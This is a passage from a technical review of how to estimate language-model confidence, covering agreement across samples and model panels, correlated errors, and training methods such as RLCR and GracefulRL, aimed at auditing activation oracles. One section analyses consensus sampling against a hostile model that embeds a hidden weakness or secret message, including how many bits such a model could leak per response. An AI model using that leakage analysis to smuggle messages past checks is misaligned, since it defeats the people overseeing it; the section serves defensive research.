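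On three sets of factual questions, the method raised AUROC by 3.8% to 7.5% over the best methods that resample one wording. Feng and colleagues also examined 50 questions to which the model definitely did not know the answer. The copies failed to agree on 36% of them, agreed on "I don't know" for 54%, and agreed on a wrong answer for 10%. Rewording therefore exposes most cases in which the model doesn't know the answer, but some errors persist across every version of the question.

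The simplest part of this method requires almost nothing extra from an auditor, who can split ten samples from an activation oracle across five wordings, two samples each, instead of using one wording for all ten. An oracle that switches from yes to no when someone adds "Hi" would then correctly get a low agreement rate.

### How the consensus formed

Discussion can also destroy the information in a vote. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a published system for medical questions that samples eight answers with explanations. If the answers disagree, it searches a medical library for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds.

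On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, final agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.512, mostly because the stopping rule leaves nearly every question with 100% agreement. In later rounds, the prompt also includes the earlier answers and an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which in effect tells the model to converge. Agreement in the first round, before any discussion, had an AUROC of 0.677. That round is ordinary consensus sampling, so the poor result for the final vote does not apply to independent samples. If a system adds discussion, the first vote is therefore worth saving as the measure of confidence.

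Wang and colleagues then tried to recover more from the system's log. They used logistic regression to combine 34 features into one score, including how often the leading answer changed, how long a minority held out and how many of the retrieved documents were new. In the log, 13.4% of answers were wrong when the first round was unanimous, and 58.2% when agreement came only in the fourth round. But the combined score was usually little better than a simple count of the first votes. With Qwen3-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.696, against 0.677 for the first vote alone. On the medical part of another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, it reached 0.704, against 0.703 for the entropy of the first vote. The gain was larger with Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, at 0.825 against 0.790.

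Neither helps when the first round is unanimous, since there is no disagreement to record. The first round was unanimous on 746 MedQA questions (59%), and the system was wrong on 100 of them. On MedXpertQA, a harder set of expert-level questions, 29% of first votes were unanimous, and 79.0% of those were wrong. An agreement threshold that works well on ordinary exam questions could do more harm than good on questions this hard.

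When the vote is unanimous, Wang and colleagues also check the explanations. If the eight samples rest on the same knowledge, their explanations should be compatible, but if they share a misconception, each might come with a different, made-up explanation. A second model therefore estimates how far the explanations' concluding sentences entail each other. This method has some merit, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA, but the explanations for a learned misconception are evidently often consistent too.

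Their other check tries to overturn the consensus:

1. The model receives the unanimous answer and writes two to four search queries for evidence against it.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents.
3. All eight candidates answer again with these documents in front of them. The prompt asks them to reconsider, but to change their answer only if the evidence warrants it.
4. The share of candidates that keep the original answer becomes the confidence.

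Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. Control runs on MedQA show that the evidence itself causes the changes. The sceptical instruction without documents overturned nothing, and documents about other questions overturned 1.0% of wrong answers. Relevant documents with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones, almost the same as in the full test.

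The test overturns wrong answers more often than right ones, but its practical value is smaller than one might expect from the percentages. On MedQA it overturned about 14 of the 100 wrong answers and 27 of the 646 right ones. If the system abstained on all 41, the error rate among the rest would be 86/705, or 12.2%, down from 13.4%. Using the exact share of candidates that keep the answer works better than a simple majority, with an AUROC of 0.642. Adding the check of the explanations raises this to 0.685, and also adding the probability of the generated text raises it to 0.730.

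The framework also sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For each possible threshold, it counts the n labelled questions that would get an answer and the E errors among them. It then computes the probability of E or fewer errors if the true error rate were α, the highest rate the user accepts:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ E)

A small p means that a true error rate above α is unlikely. The method tests 20 thresholds in each of two groups of questions, so it requires p to be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125 to limit the chance that a threshold passes by luck. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate of at most 15% takes 42 answers. With α = 15%, the certified threshold kept 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA answers and lowered the observed error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%. The guarantee is less impressive, because the unanimous answers already had an error rate below 15% before any were removed. Certifying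 10% required more labelled questions and kept only 21.9% of the answers.

These tests cover multiple-choice questions and models with about eight billion parameters. The counter-evidence test also needs a library that contains relevant documents. No document describes what a given activation vector represents, so an activation oracle would need a different source of counter-evidence, such as the output of another interpretability method.

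### A panel of different models

Asking a second model trained on different data can also reveal a model's repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They then ran the first model's answers through a second model and trained a probe on each model's activations. Combining the two probes improved detection on all four models they tested.

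A panel can do something similar without training or access to activations. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Ning Liu puts each problem once to four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The models do not see each other's work, and the panel returns the most common answer. The table shows what happens if the user keeps only unanimous answers:

| Benchmark | Problems | Accuracy on all | Coverage if unanimous | Precision if unanimous |
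|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

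Unanimity filters out wrong answers very well on maths, but the two perfect scores come from only ten and six problems. Even ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true precision as low as 74%. Unanimity fails most clearly on MMLU-Pro, where the panel was unanimous on 480 questions and wrong on 143 of them. No agreement threshold can catch those errors, because the panel already agreed completely.

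The GPQA figure, 20 right answers out of 26, is less certain than it looks. Liu examined all six errors. Two were right answers that the grading software rejected because of their format. In a third, the models gave an enthalpy as 1900 kJ/mol where the answer key has 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity in another unit. Counting the first two as right would raise the precision to 85%, and accepting the third as well would raise it to 88%. The grader may have rejected other right answers too, because the panel's accuracy on all GPQA questions, 36.9%, is very low for such strong models. The remaining three look like shared errors. In one, all four models made the same modelling assumption about a particle accelerator and arrived at 2500 revolutions instead of 3536.

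### When several models make the same mistake

A unanimous error requires two things: all the models have to be wrong, and they have to choose the same wrong answer. Liu derives a formula for the chance of this. Let a be the average accuracy of n models, ρ the correlation between their errors, and w the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. With b = 1/ρ − 1, the probability of a unanimous error is

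wⁿ · [(1 − a)b / b] · [((1 − a)b + 1) / (b + 1)] · … · [((1 − a)b + n − 1) / (b + n − 1)]

The factors after wⁿ give the probability that all n models are wrong. They come from a statistical model in which questions vary in difficulty, so if one model is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Four models that are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of questions if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, b equals 1 and all four are wrong on 0.2 · 0.6 · 0.733 · 0.8 = 7.0% of questions, 44 times as many. How often they also agree on the same wrong answer depends on w. If half of all wrong answers are the same one, the panel is unanimously wrong on 0.4% of questions, and if 90% are, on 4.6%. A panel is therefore safer on open questions with many possible wrong answers than on multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong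 option.

This simple version fails when several wrong answers are popular. On MMLU-Pro it predicted unanimous errors on 41% of questions, but the actual rate was 14.3%. A version that measures how often each of the most common wrong answers occurs predicted 15.5%. Both versions need labelled questions from the same field to measure accuracy and correlation.

Liu reports high error correlations, averaging 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Changing the model removes some of the shared error, but less than one might expect from four developers.

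For numerical estimates, the effect of correlation has a simple form. If n estimates have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Thirty estimates from different models are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models would be worth more than 1/0.591, or 1.69. Repeated estimates from a single model are worse still. Their errors correlate at 0.906, so even unlimited samples are worth only 1.10 independent estimates.

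In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. But human forecasters face such surprises too, so surprises alone can't easily explain the gap.

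Models from different companies may also share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no connection between them. The study also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A panel of the best available models may therefore offer less variety than a panel of weaker ones, and a user should measure how often the models make the same errors before counting their votes as separate evidence.

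A vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the benchmark's questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found. It covers only models that were wrong, on questions with a fixed list of options, whereas the 9.6% covers all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those where the second model was right or gave varying answers, on questions without fixed options.

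### Several models or more samples

Adding other models improves the answer more reliably than it improves the confidence estimate. On AIME 2024, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model, matching the number of answers and the average accuracy. The panels' majority answer was right more often, by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, but their agreement rate was worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the gain in accuracy almost disappeared. A user deciding which answers to trust may therefore learn more from ten samples from one good model than from one sample from each of several models, even though one model's samples share errors. This evidence comes mainly from 30 problems, so it needs a larger test.

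A panel also allows a different kind of early stopping. Liu asked two models first and consulted the other two only when the first two disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA. It suits a user who wants an answer to every question. A user who keeps only unanimous answers is better off stopping when the first two models disagree and asking the others only when they agree.

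Combining agreement with the models' own confidence can work better than using either alone. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Accepting only unanimous answers with high stated confidence gave a precision of 97.87% at a coverage of 47%. When the panel answered every question, a vote weighted by confidence was only slightly more accurate than the best single model (83.43% against 82.42%). All three models received the same search results, so one misleading source could mislead them all. When the models debated before voting, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. Kota attributes this to confident wrong answers that persuaded models with the right one. As in the medical system, the votes were more useful before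 the models saw each other's answers.

A panel is harder to assemble for an activation oracle than for a medical question. A model has to learn to read the target's activations, so the panel would probably consist of oracles trained for the same target, perhaps from the same starting model and on much of the same data. Their errors may well be correlated more like errors across one model's samples than errors across four unrelated models. Training the oracles on different question sets might reduce this correlation.

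### When a model in the panel may be hostile

A majority vote is meant to correct accidental errors, and it offers little protection if one of the models has been deliberately corrupted and its harmful outputs look harmless. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses this case, using the examples of computer code with a hidden weakness and ordinary text or images that contain a secret message. In some cases, inspecting the output provably cannot reveal the hidden content. The paper's algorithm instead uses the probability that each model assigns to the output. If one model produces an output that another would have been about as likely to produce, the output is unlikely to contain something that only the first model would have put there.

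The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k models.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these values divided by the mean of all k.
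4. If y is rejected, start again from the first step. After R rejections, abstain.

The algorithm almost always rejects an output if only one model assigns it a high probability, because the mean of its s smallest probabilities is then low. It always accepts an output to which all models assign the same probability.

The proof of the safety bound is short. Let f(y) be the mean probability of y under all k models, and g(y) the mean of the s smallest probabilities. One attempt produces y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability

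f(y) · g(y)/f(y) = g(y)

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible outputs. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

Now take any set of unsafe outputs. In one attempt, the chance of returning one of them is the sum of g(y) over that set. For every output, the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities under any other choice of s models, including the s safest. The chance per attempt is therefore at most the mean risk of the safest s models, where a model's risk is its probability of producing an unsafe output. With at most R attempts,

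risk of the algorithm ≤ R · (mean risk of the safest s models)

The bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to specify which outputs are unsafe. It also holds whatever the other k − s models do.

Consider three models, two of them safe, with s = 2 and R = 5. There are three possible outputs, and X is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 produce X 1% of the time, and Model 3 always produces it:

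| | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of all three, f | 0.367 | 0.293 | 0.340 |
| Mean of the two smallest, g | 0.250 | 0.195 | 0.010 |
| Chance of acceptance, g/f | 68% | 66% | 2.9% |
| Final probability | 52.3% | 40.8% | 2.1% |

The values of g add up to Z = 0.455, so the algorithm abstains with probability 0.545⁵, or about 4.8%. It returns X about 2.1% of the time, below the guaranteed maximum of 5 · 1% = 5%. Sampling from a model picked at random would give X 34% of the time. A user who knew that Model 1 was safe could use it alone and get X 1% of the time, so not knowing which models are safe roughly doubles the risk in this example.

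Allowing fewer attempts reduces risk but increases abstention. With R = 1, the algorithm returns X 1% of the time and abstains 54.5% of the time. With R = 10, it abstains 0.2% of the time and returns X 2.2% of the time. This is below the guaranteed maximum of 10% because nearly all runs accept an answer well before the tenth attempt.

The result also depends on s. With s = 3, the algorithm accepts every output and the risk returns to 34%. With s = 1, only the smallest probability counts. Model 3 gives A and B a probability of zero, so the algorithm never returns either. It abstains 95.1% of the time and returns X the other 4.9%, which is still within the bound. Setting s too low can therefore let one hostile model block every useful answer.

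### What the algorithm requires

The safe models have to agree enough for the algorithm to return anything. Kalai and colleagues measure this agreement by the models' overlap, the sum over all outputs of the smallest probability that any safe model assigns to each output. In the example, the overlap is 0.50 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.90. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by s, or 0.45 here, just below the true value of 0.455. If one safe model always wrote A and the other always wrote B, the overlap would be zero and the algorithm would always abstain.

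The main practical obstacle is too little overlap between models. Two models can agree on every fact and still almost never write the same paragraph, and Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. Grouping texts by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would increase the overlap but undermine the guarantee, since a hidden message can lie in the choice of words. Consensus sampling is much better suited to one-word answers. Two activation oracles that name a secret word could overlap heavily, although each would first have to be reliable enough to count as safe.

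The algorithm also needs the exact probability of any text under every model, including texts that another model wrote. Users can easily compute this for models they run themselves, but not every commercial service provides it. The proof also assumes that the probabilities are genuine, so a hostile model must not be able to misreport them.

The bound is useful only if the safe models are very safe. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gives the example of models that users can trick into harmful answers about 5% of the time. Multiplying that risk by ten gives a bound of about 50%, which is too high to be useful. The bound is better suited to harms that an honest model would almost never produce by accident, such as a particular secret message. If the safe models have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that message, multiplying by ten still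 gives a bound of only one in 100 million.

The guarantee also covers only one response at a time. A hostile model can still influence which of the acceptable outputs the user receives, and Kalai and colleagues show that this influence can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response. With R = 5 that is about 2.6 bits, but over 1,000 responses the leak could reach about 2,600 bits, enough for a short message.

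Like a vote, this algorithm fails when the models share an error. Suppose X is a false answer instead of a harmful one, and two honest models have both learned it and give it 90% of the time. With R = 5, the bound is 450%, which rules out nothing, and the algorithm will usually return X. The algorithm also does not attach a probability to its answers, so the user in the worked example receives A or B with no indication of which is more likely to be right. The acceptance rates of 68% and 66% reflect how similar the models' probabilities are, and would be the same if both answers were false.

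## How a model is trained to state its uncertainty

A grader who knows the right answer can catch a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample, which an agreement filter would miss. If training then penalises confidence in that falsehood, the model can learn to give it low confidence. For example, after enough graded sums, the imagined oracle that replies "10" to every sum could learn to attach a confidence close to zero to that reply. A model trained this way also needs only one generation per question, and the user can read its confidence next to the answer.

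The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the form of the report: a number, a label, a phrase of doubt, or "I don't know".
2. Collect questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and grade the results.
3. Choose a training signal, meaning a rule that turns the grades into something the model can learn from, and train the model on it.
4. Test the model on kinds of questions that did not occur in training.

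A number is the most flexible way to report uncertainty, because each user can set a threshold based on how harmful an error would be. A label such as "low" is easier to read but less detailed, and a phrase such as "probably" may mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another. A model trained to say "I don't know" applies the same threshold for every user, so a user who would have accepted more risk never sees the answer.

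The graded questions must include some that the model can't answer, or it won't learn to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, created such cases from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two different paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each of the 20,000 training questions. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. For a second training set, made up of maths problems, they kept only problems with numerical answers, because software can check these almost perfectly and grading errors can destabilise training. Researchers could build similar cases for an activation oracle by asking it for the secret word and giving it activations from a model that has no secret.

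### Supervised training on success rates

The simplest training signal is a written target that the model learns to imitate. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced this approach in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). Damani and colleagues describe the method as fine-tuning GPT-3 to predict a confidence from a question and an answer, with measured accuracy as the target.

One way to get such targets is to sort the questions into kinds and measure the model's accuracy on each. If it solves 30 out of 100 problems of one kind, every training example of that kind ends with "30%". Another way is to have the model answer each question twenty times and use the share of correct answers as the target. This share can differ from the agreement rate. If the model gives the same wrong answer all twenty times, the agreement rate is 100% and the target is 0%.

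The targets describe the model at the time they were measured, so they become outdated if later training makes it more accurate. A model trained by imitation can also learn the wrong cues. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) covers models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings and should abstain if the scene doesn't contain the answer. After supervised training, the models gave the same response to a question whatever the scene. A simple classifier given only the text of the question did equally well, which means the models had learned which questions tend to be unanswerable and largely ignored the images.

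An activation oracle could fail in the same way, by learning to state low confidence on questions about system prompts, which are usually hard, without using the activations. An auditor can test for this by asking one question about many activations. If the stated confidence barely changes while the accuracy does, the confidence depends on the question alone.

### A separate predictor of correctness

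It is also possible to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second system to predict whether its answers are right. The cheapest version is a linear probe. The researcher records the model's activations φ at the end of each graded answer, and the probe computes

q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·φ))

where θ is a list of weights and q is the confidence. Training adjusts the weights to minimise −ln q for right answers and −ln(1 − q) for wrong ones, so a confident error is very costly.

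Damani and colleagues tried such a probe on a model that they had trained for correctness alone. On HotpotQA, the probe was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55. Its confidence roughly matched how often the model was right overall but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A second language model of the same size, which reads the question and the written solution, did better, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but this approach requires training and running two large models instead of one.

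Using the last layer may partly explain the probe's weakness. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict wrong answers in a different set-up and got the strongest signal from the middle layers. Tan and colleagues' probes also did far better than chance, at least on questions from the dataset the probes were trained on.

Adding a probe on an activation oracle's own activations would take little extra work, since the auditor already has the software to record them. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead proposes training the model and a readout of its confidence together. When the model writes its confidence as text, training has to sample and score the number before making it more or less likely. A readout computes the number directly from the activations, so training can calculate how each weight should change to reduce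 the error.

### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a question, the software gives each one a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, so nobody has to write a target response. Most reasoning models get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages them to guess rather than say "I don't know".

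The obvious correction is to give abstention a reward λ between 0 and 1. If a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, an answer with probability p of being right gets p on average, so answering is better than abstaining only if p is greater than λ. This makes λ a confidence threshold. At λ = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 0.8 relative to abstaining and a right answer gains 0.2, the same four-to-one ratio as for any 80% threshold.

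The model learns from this signal only which side of the threshold it is on. Damani and colleagues trained a model with λ = 0.5, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence instead. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, slightly better than the 0.37 of a model trained only for correctness.

Training can also produce a model that always abstains. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, first observed this in a maze, where a small network could either look for the exit or retreat to a safe square nearby. With one common training algorithm, the network soon stopped retreating when the reward for retreating was 0.1, and it learned to retreat every time at every reward they tested from 0.3 upwards. A language model also ended up always abstaining on maths problems at λ = 0.4. Once nearly all responses to a question are abstentions, they all earn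 the same reward, so none is above average and the model has almost nothing to learn from.

Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − λ) · ln P(right) + λ · ln(1 − P(wrong))

where P(right) and P(wrong) are the probabilities that the model answers a question correctly and incorrectly. Because of the logarithm, raising P(right) from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so rare successes keep a strong influence. In the maths experiment where ordinary training collapsed, the model now got 21% of the training problems right and abstained on 58%.

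Under this formula, the model should sometimes attempt even questions it will probably get wrong. If its probability p of answering a question correctly is below λ, the formula's value is highest when the model attempts the question a share (1 − λ)/(1 − p) of the time. With λ = 0.8 and p = 0.5, that share is 40%, whereas the simple reward is highest when the model never attempts the question.

Arora and colleagues trained one model on five values of λ at once, each with its own instruction in the prompt, from "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME competition problems, the model answered 79.1% wrongly under the most optimistic instruction and 8.9% under the most careful one, while the share it answered correctly fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model never abstained under the optimistic instruction, that share fell from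 20.9% to 17.8%, and precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose from 21% to 67%.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They prompt the model to write four things in order, each between its own pair of tags: its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They add a reward for keeping to this format. In the longer version of the prompt, they ask for specific weak points instead of general remarks, and tell the model not to correct them.

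The reward for the answer and its confidence is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The possible rewards are as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.94 | −0.56 |
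| 100% | 1 | −1 |

A model trained for correctness alone loses nothing by being certain of a wrong answer, while here certainty turns a reward of 0 into −1. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q²

The model's average reward, 2pq − q², is largest when its stated confidence q equals the probability p that its answer is correct, because the slope with respect to q, 2p − 2q, is zero there. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states either 100% or 20%. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Damani and colleagues also prove that subtracting the squared error from the reward for correctness never gives a less probable answer a higher average reward than a more probable one.

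*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by starting from abstention. Suppose a user shows an answer only if its confidence is at least t. The reward is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one, so showing an answer raises the expected reward only if its probability of being right is above t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an answer with confidence q is shown for every t up to q, and its average reward is q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², the rewards in the table. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, rather than for a single threshold as a fixed reward for abstention does.

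### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters. The model wrote 32 responses to each training question, for a total of 640,000 graded responses on the HotpotQA set. The table compares the results with those of the untrained model, a model trained for correctness alone, and the two separate predictors, which judge the answers of the correctness-trained model. "Unfamiliar" is the average over six datasets not used in training, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

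| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| With second language model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA, and the small difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model trained only for correctness, which stated a confidence above 90% for nearly every answer. That model had never been trained to state a confidence, so the researchers got one by adding a sentence to the end of its response. It was therefore likely to do poorly, and comparing RLCR with the separate predictors is a harder test.

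In one example, three versions of the model were given no text about who won an oceanography prize in 2018, and all three named the wrong person. The untrained model stated 95% confidence, the model trained for correctness stated 100%, and the RLCR model stated 25%.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When RLCR's model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shortened from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same kind of analysis only slightly lowered its ECE, to 0.34.

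On unfamiliar questions, calibration was much better than before but still not good, and it varied widely between datasets. On TriviaQA, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.06. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time but had an ECE of 0.30, far worse than the 0.09 of the model trained for correctness. That model is almost always certain, which suits an easy dataset. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.88 for the model trained for correctness.

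RLCR answered most CommonsenseQA questions correctly but few SimpleQA questions, so its calibration errors must consist mostly of too little confidence on the first dataset and too much on the second. Its confidence evidently did not reflect how hard each kind of question was, so a threshold chosen on familiar questions could discard too many answers in one new field and keep too many in another. The ranking of answers by confidence held up better, with an average AUROC of 0.68 on the unfamiliar datasets. Adjusting the confidence values using a small number of graded answers from the new field might therefore correct much of the error.

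Training on maths gave a similar improvement. Accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% without it, and the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The second language model also had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, but it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up after the researchers first trained the model to imitate 500 sample analyses based on the work of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. But this version's accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-sentence warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

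The benefit also depends on the starting model. RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B, a common basis for activation oracles. On unfamiliar questions, however, Qwen3-8B reached an average of 0.17, the best of the three.

For an activation oracle, the graded questions would have to come from cases with planted secrets or known instructions, like those Karvonen and colleagues used for training. In a real audit, the auditor asks about things nobody planted, so the results on unfamiliar questions are probably the better guide to what to expect.

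### Two methods from 2026

Guo and colleagues give a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is RLCR's reward in another notation, and the results are similar. On factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The model still got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong, but a user could now recognise most of these answers as doubtful.

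Guo and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations before and after training. These changed little, and the largest changes in the model's output were at the position where it writes its confidence. They conclude that the model already contained some information about its own reliability before this training, and that the training teaches it to report it. If that also holds for activation oracles, fairly little training might be enough to teach them to state their uncertainty.

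The second method has the model write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seems unreliable, so that other software can look up the missing fact before the model answers. The reward is 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 3.5p with the marker and 5p − 2(1 − p) without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when p is below 2/3.5, or about 57%.

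After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy over six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the whole gain could come from learning the answer format. Before training, the model ended only 58.9% of its responses with an answer in the required form, compared with 99.9% afterwards. If the responses without one were all counted as wrong, the model was already right on about 30% of the others.

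GracefulRL is an alternative for users who want the model to abstain by itself. Arora and colleagues, who developed GracefulRL, compared it with an RLCR model whose answers they discarded when its confidence was below a threshold. On maths problems, GracefulRL gave more right answers at the same or a lower error rate, at both model sizes tested. But it doesn't attach a confidence level to the answers it gives, so a user can't tell whether one has a 60% or a 95% chance of being right.

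### How willing current models are to abstain

Most models have not been trained this way. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some questions lack a necessary detail. For example, one asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

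Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two chat models for reasoning made them abstain 24% less, on average, on questions that called for abstention. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the fields the reasoning training covered. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. In a third model, whose developers published a copy after every stage of training, abstention fell at the stage that rewards correct answers, as one would expect when expressing doubt earns no reward.

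These models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with their chat versions and found that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered. They also wrote long chains of reasoning about unanswerable questions.

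*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on features that the game *Minecraft* gained after a cut-off date. Without documents to consult, the models responded that they lacked the information on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. With five passages from the game's older documentation, they did so on 56.4%. Thirteen of the models can run with reasoning on or off. Without documents, turning reasoning on significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 percentage points on average, and increased it in none. With documents, the effect differed from model to model. Neither newer nor larger models were significantly better at abstaining.

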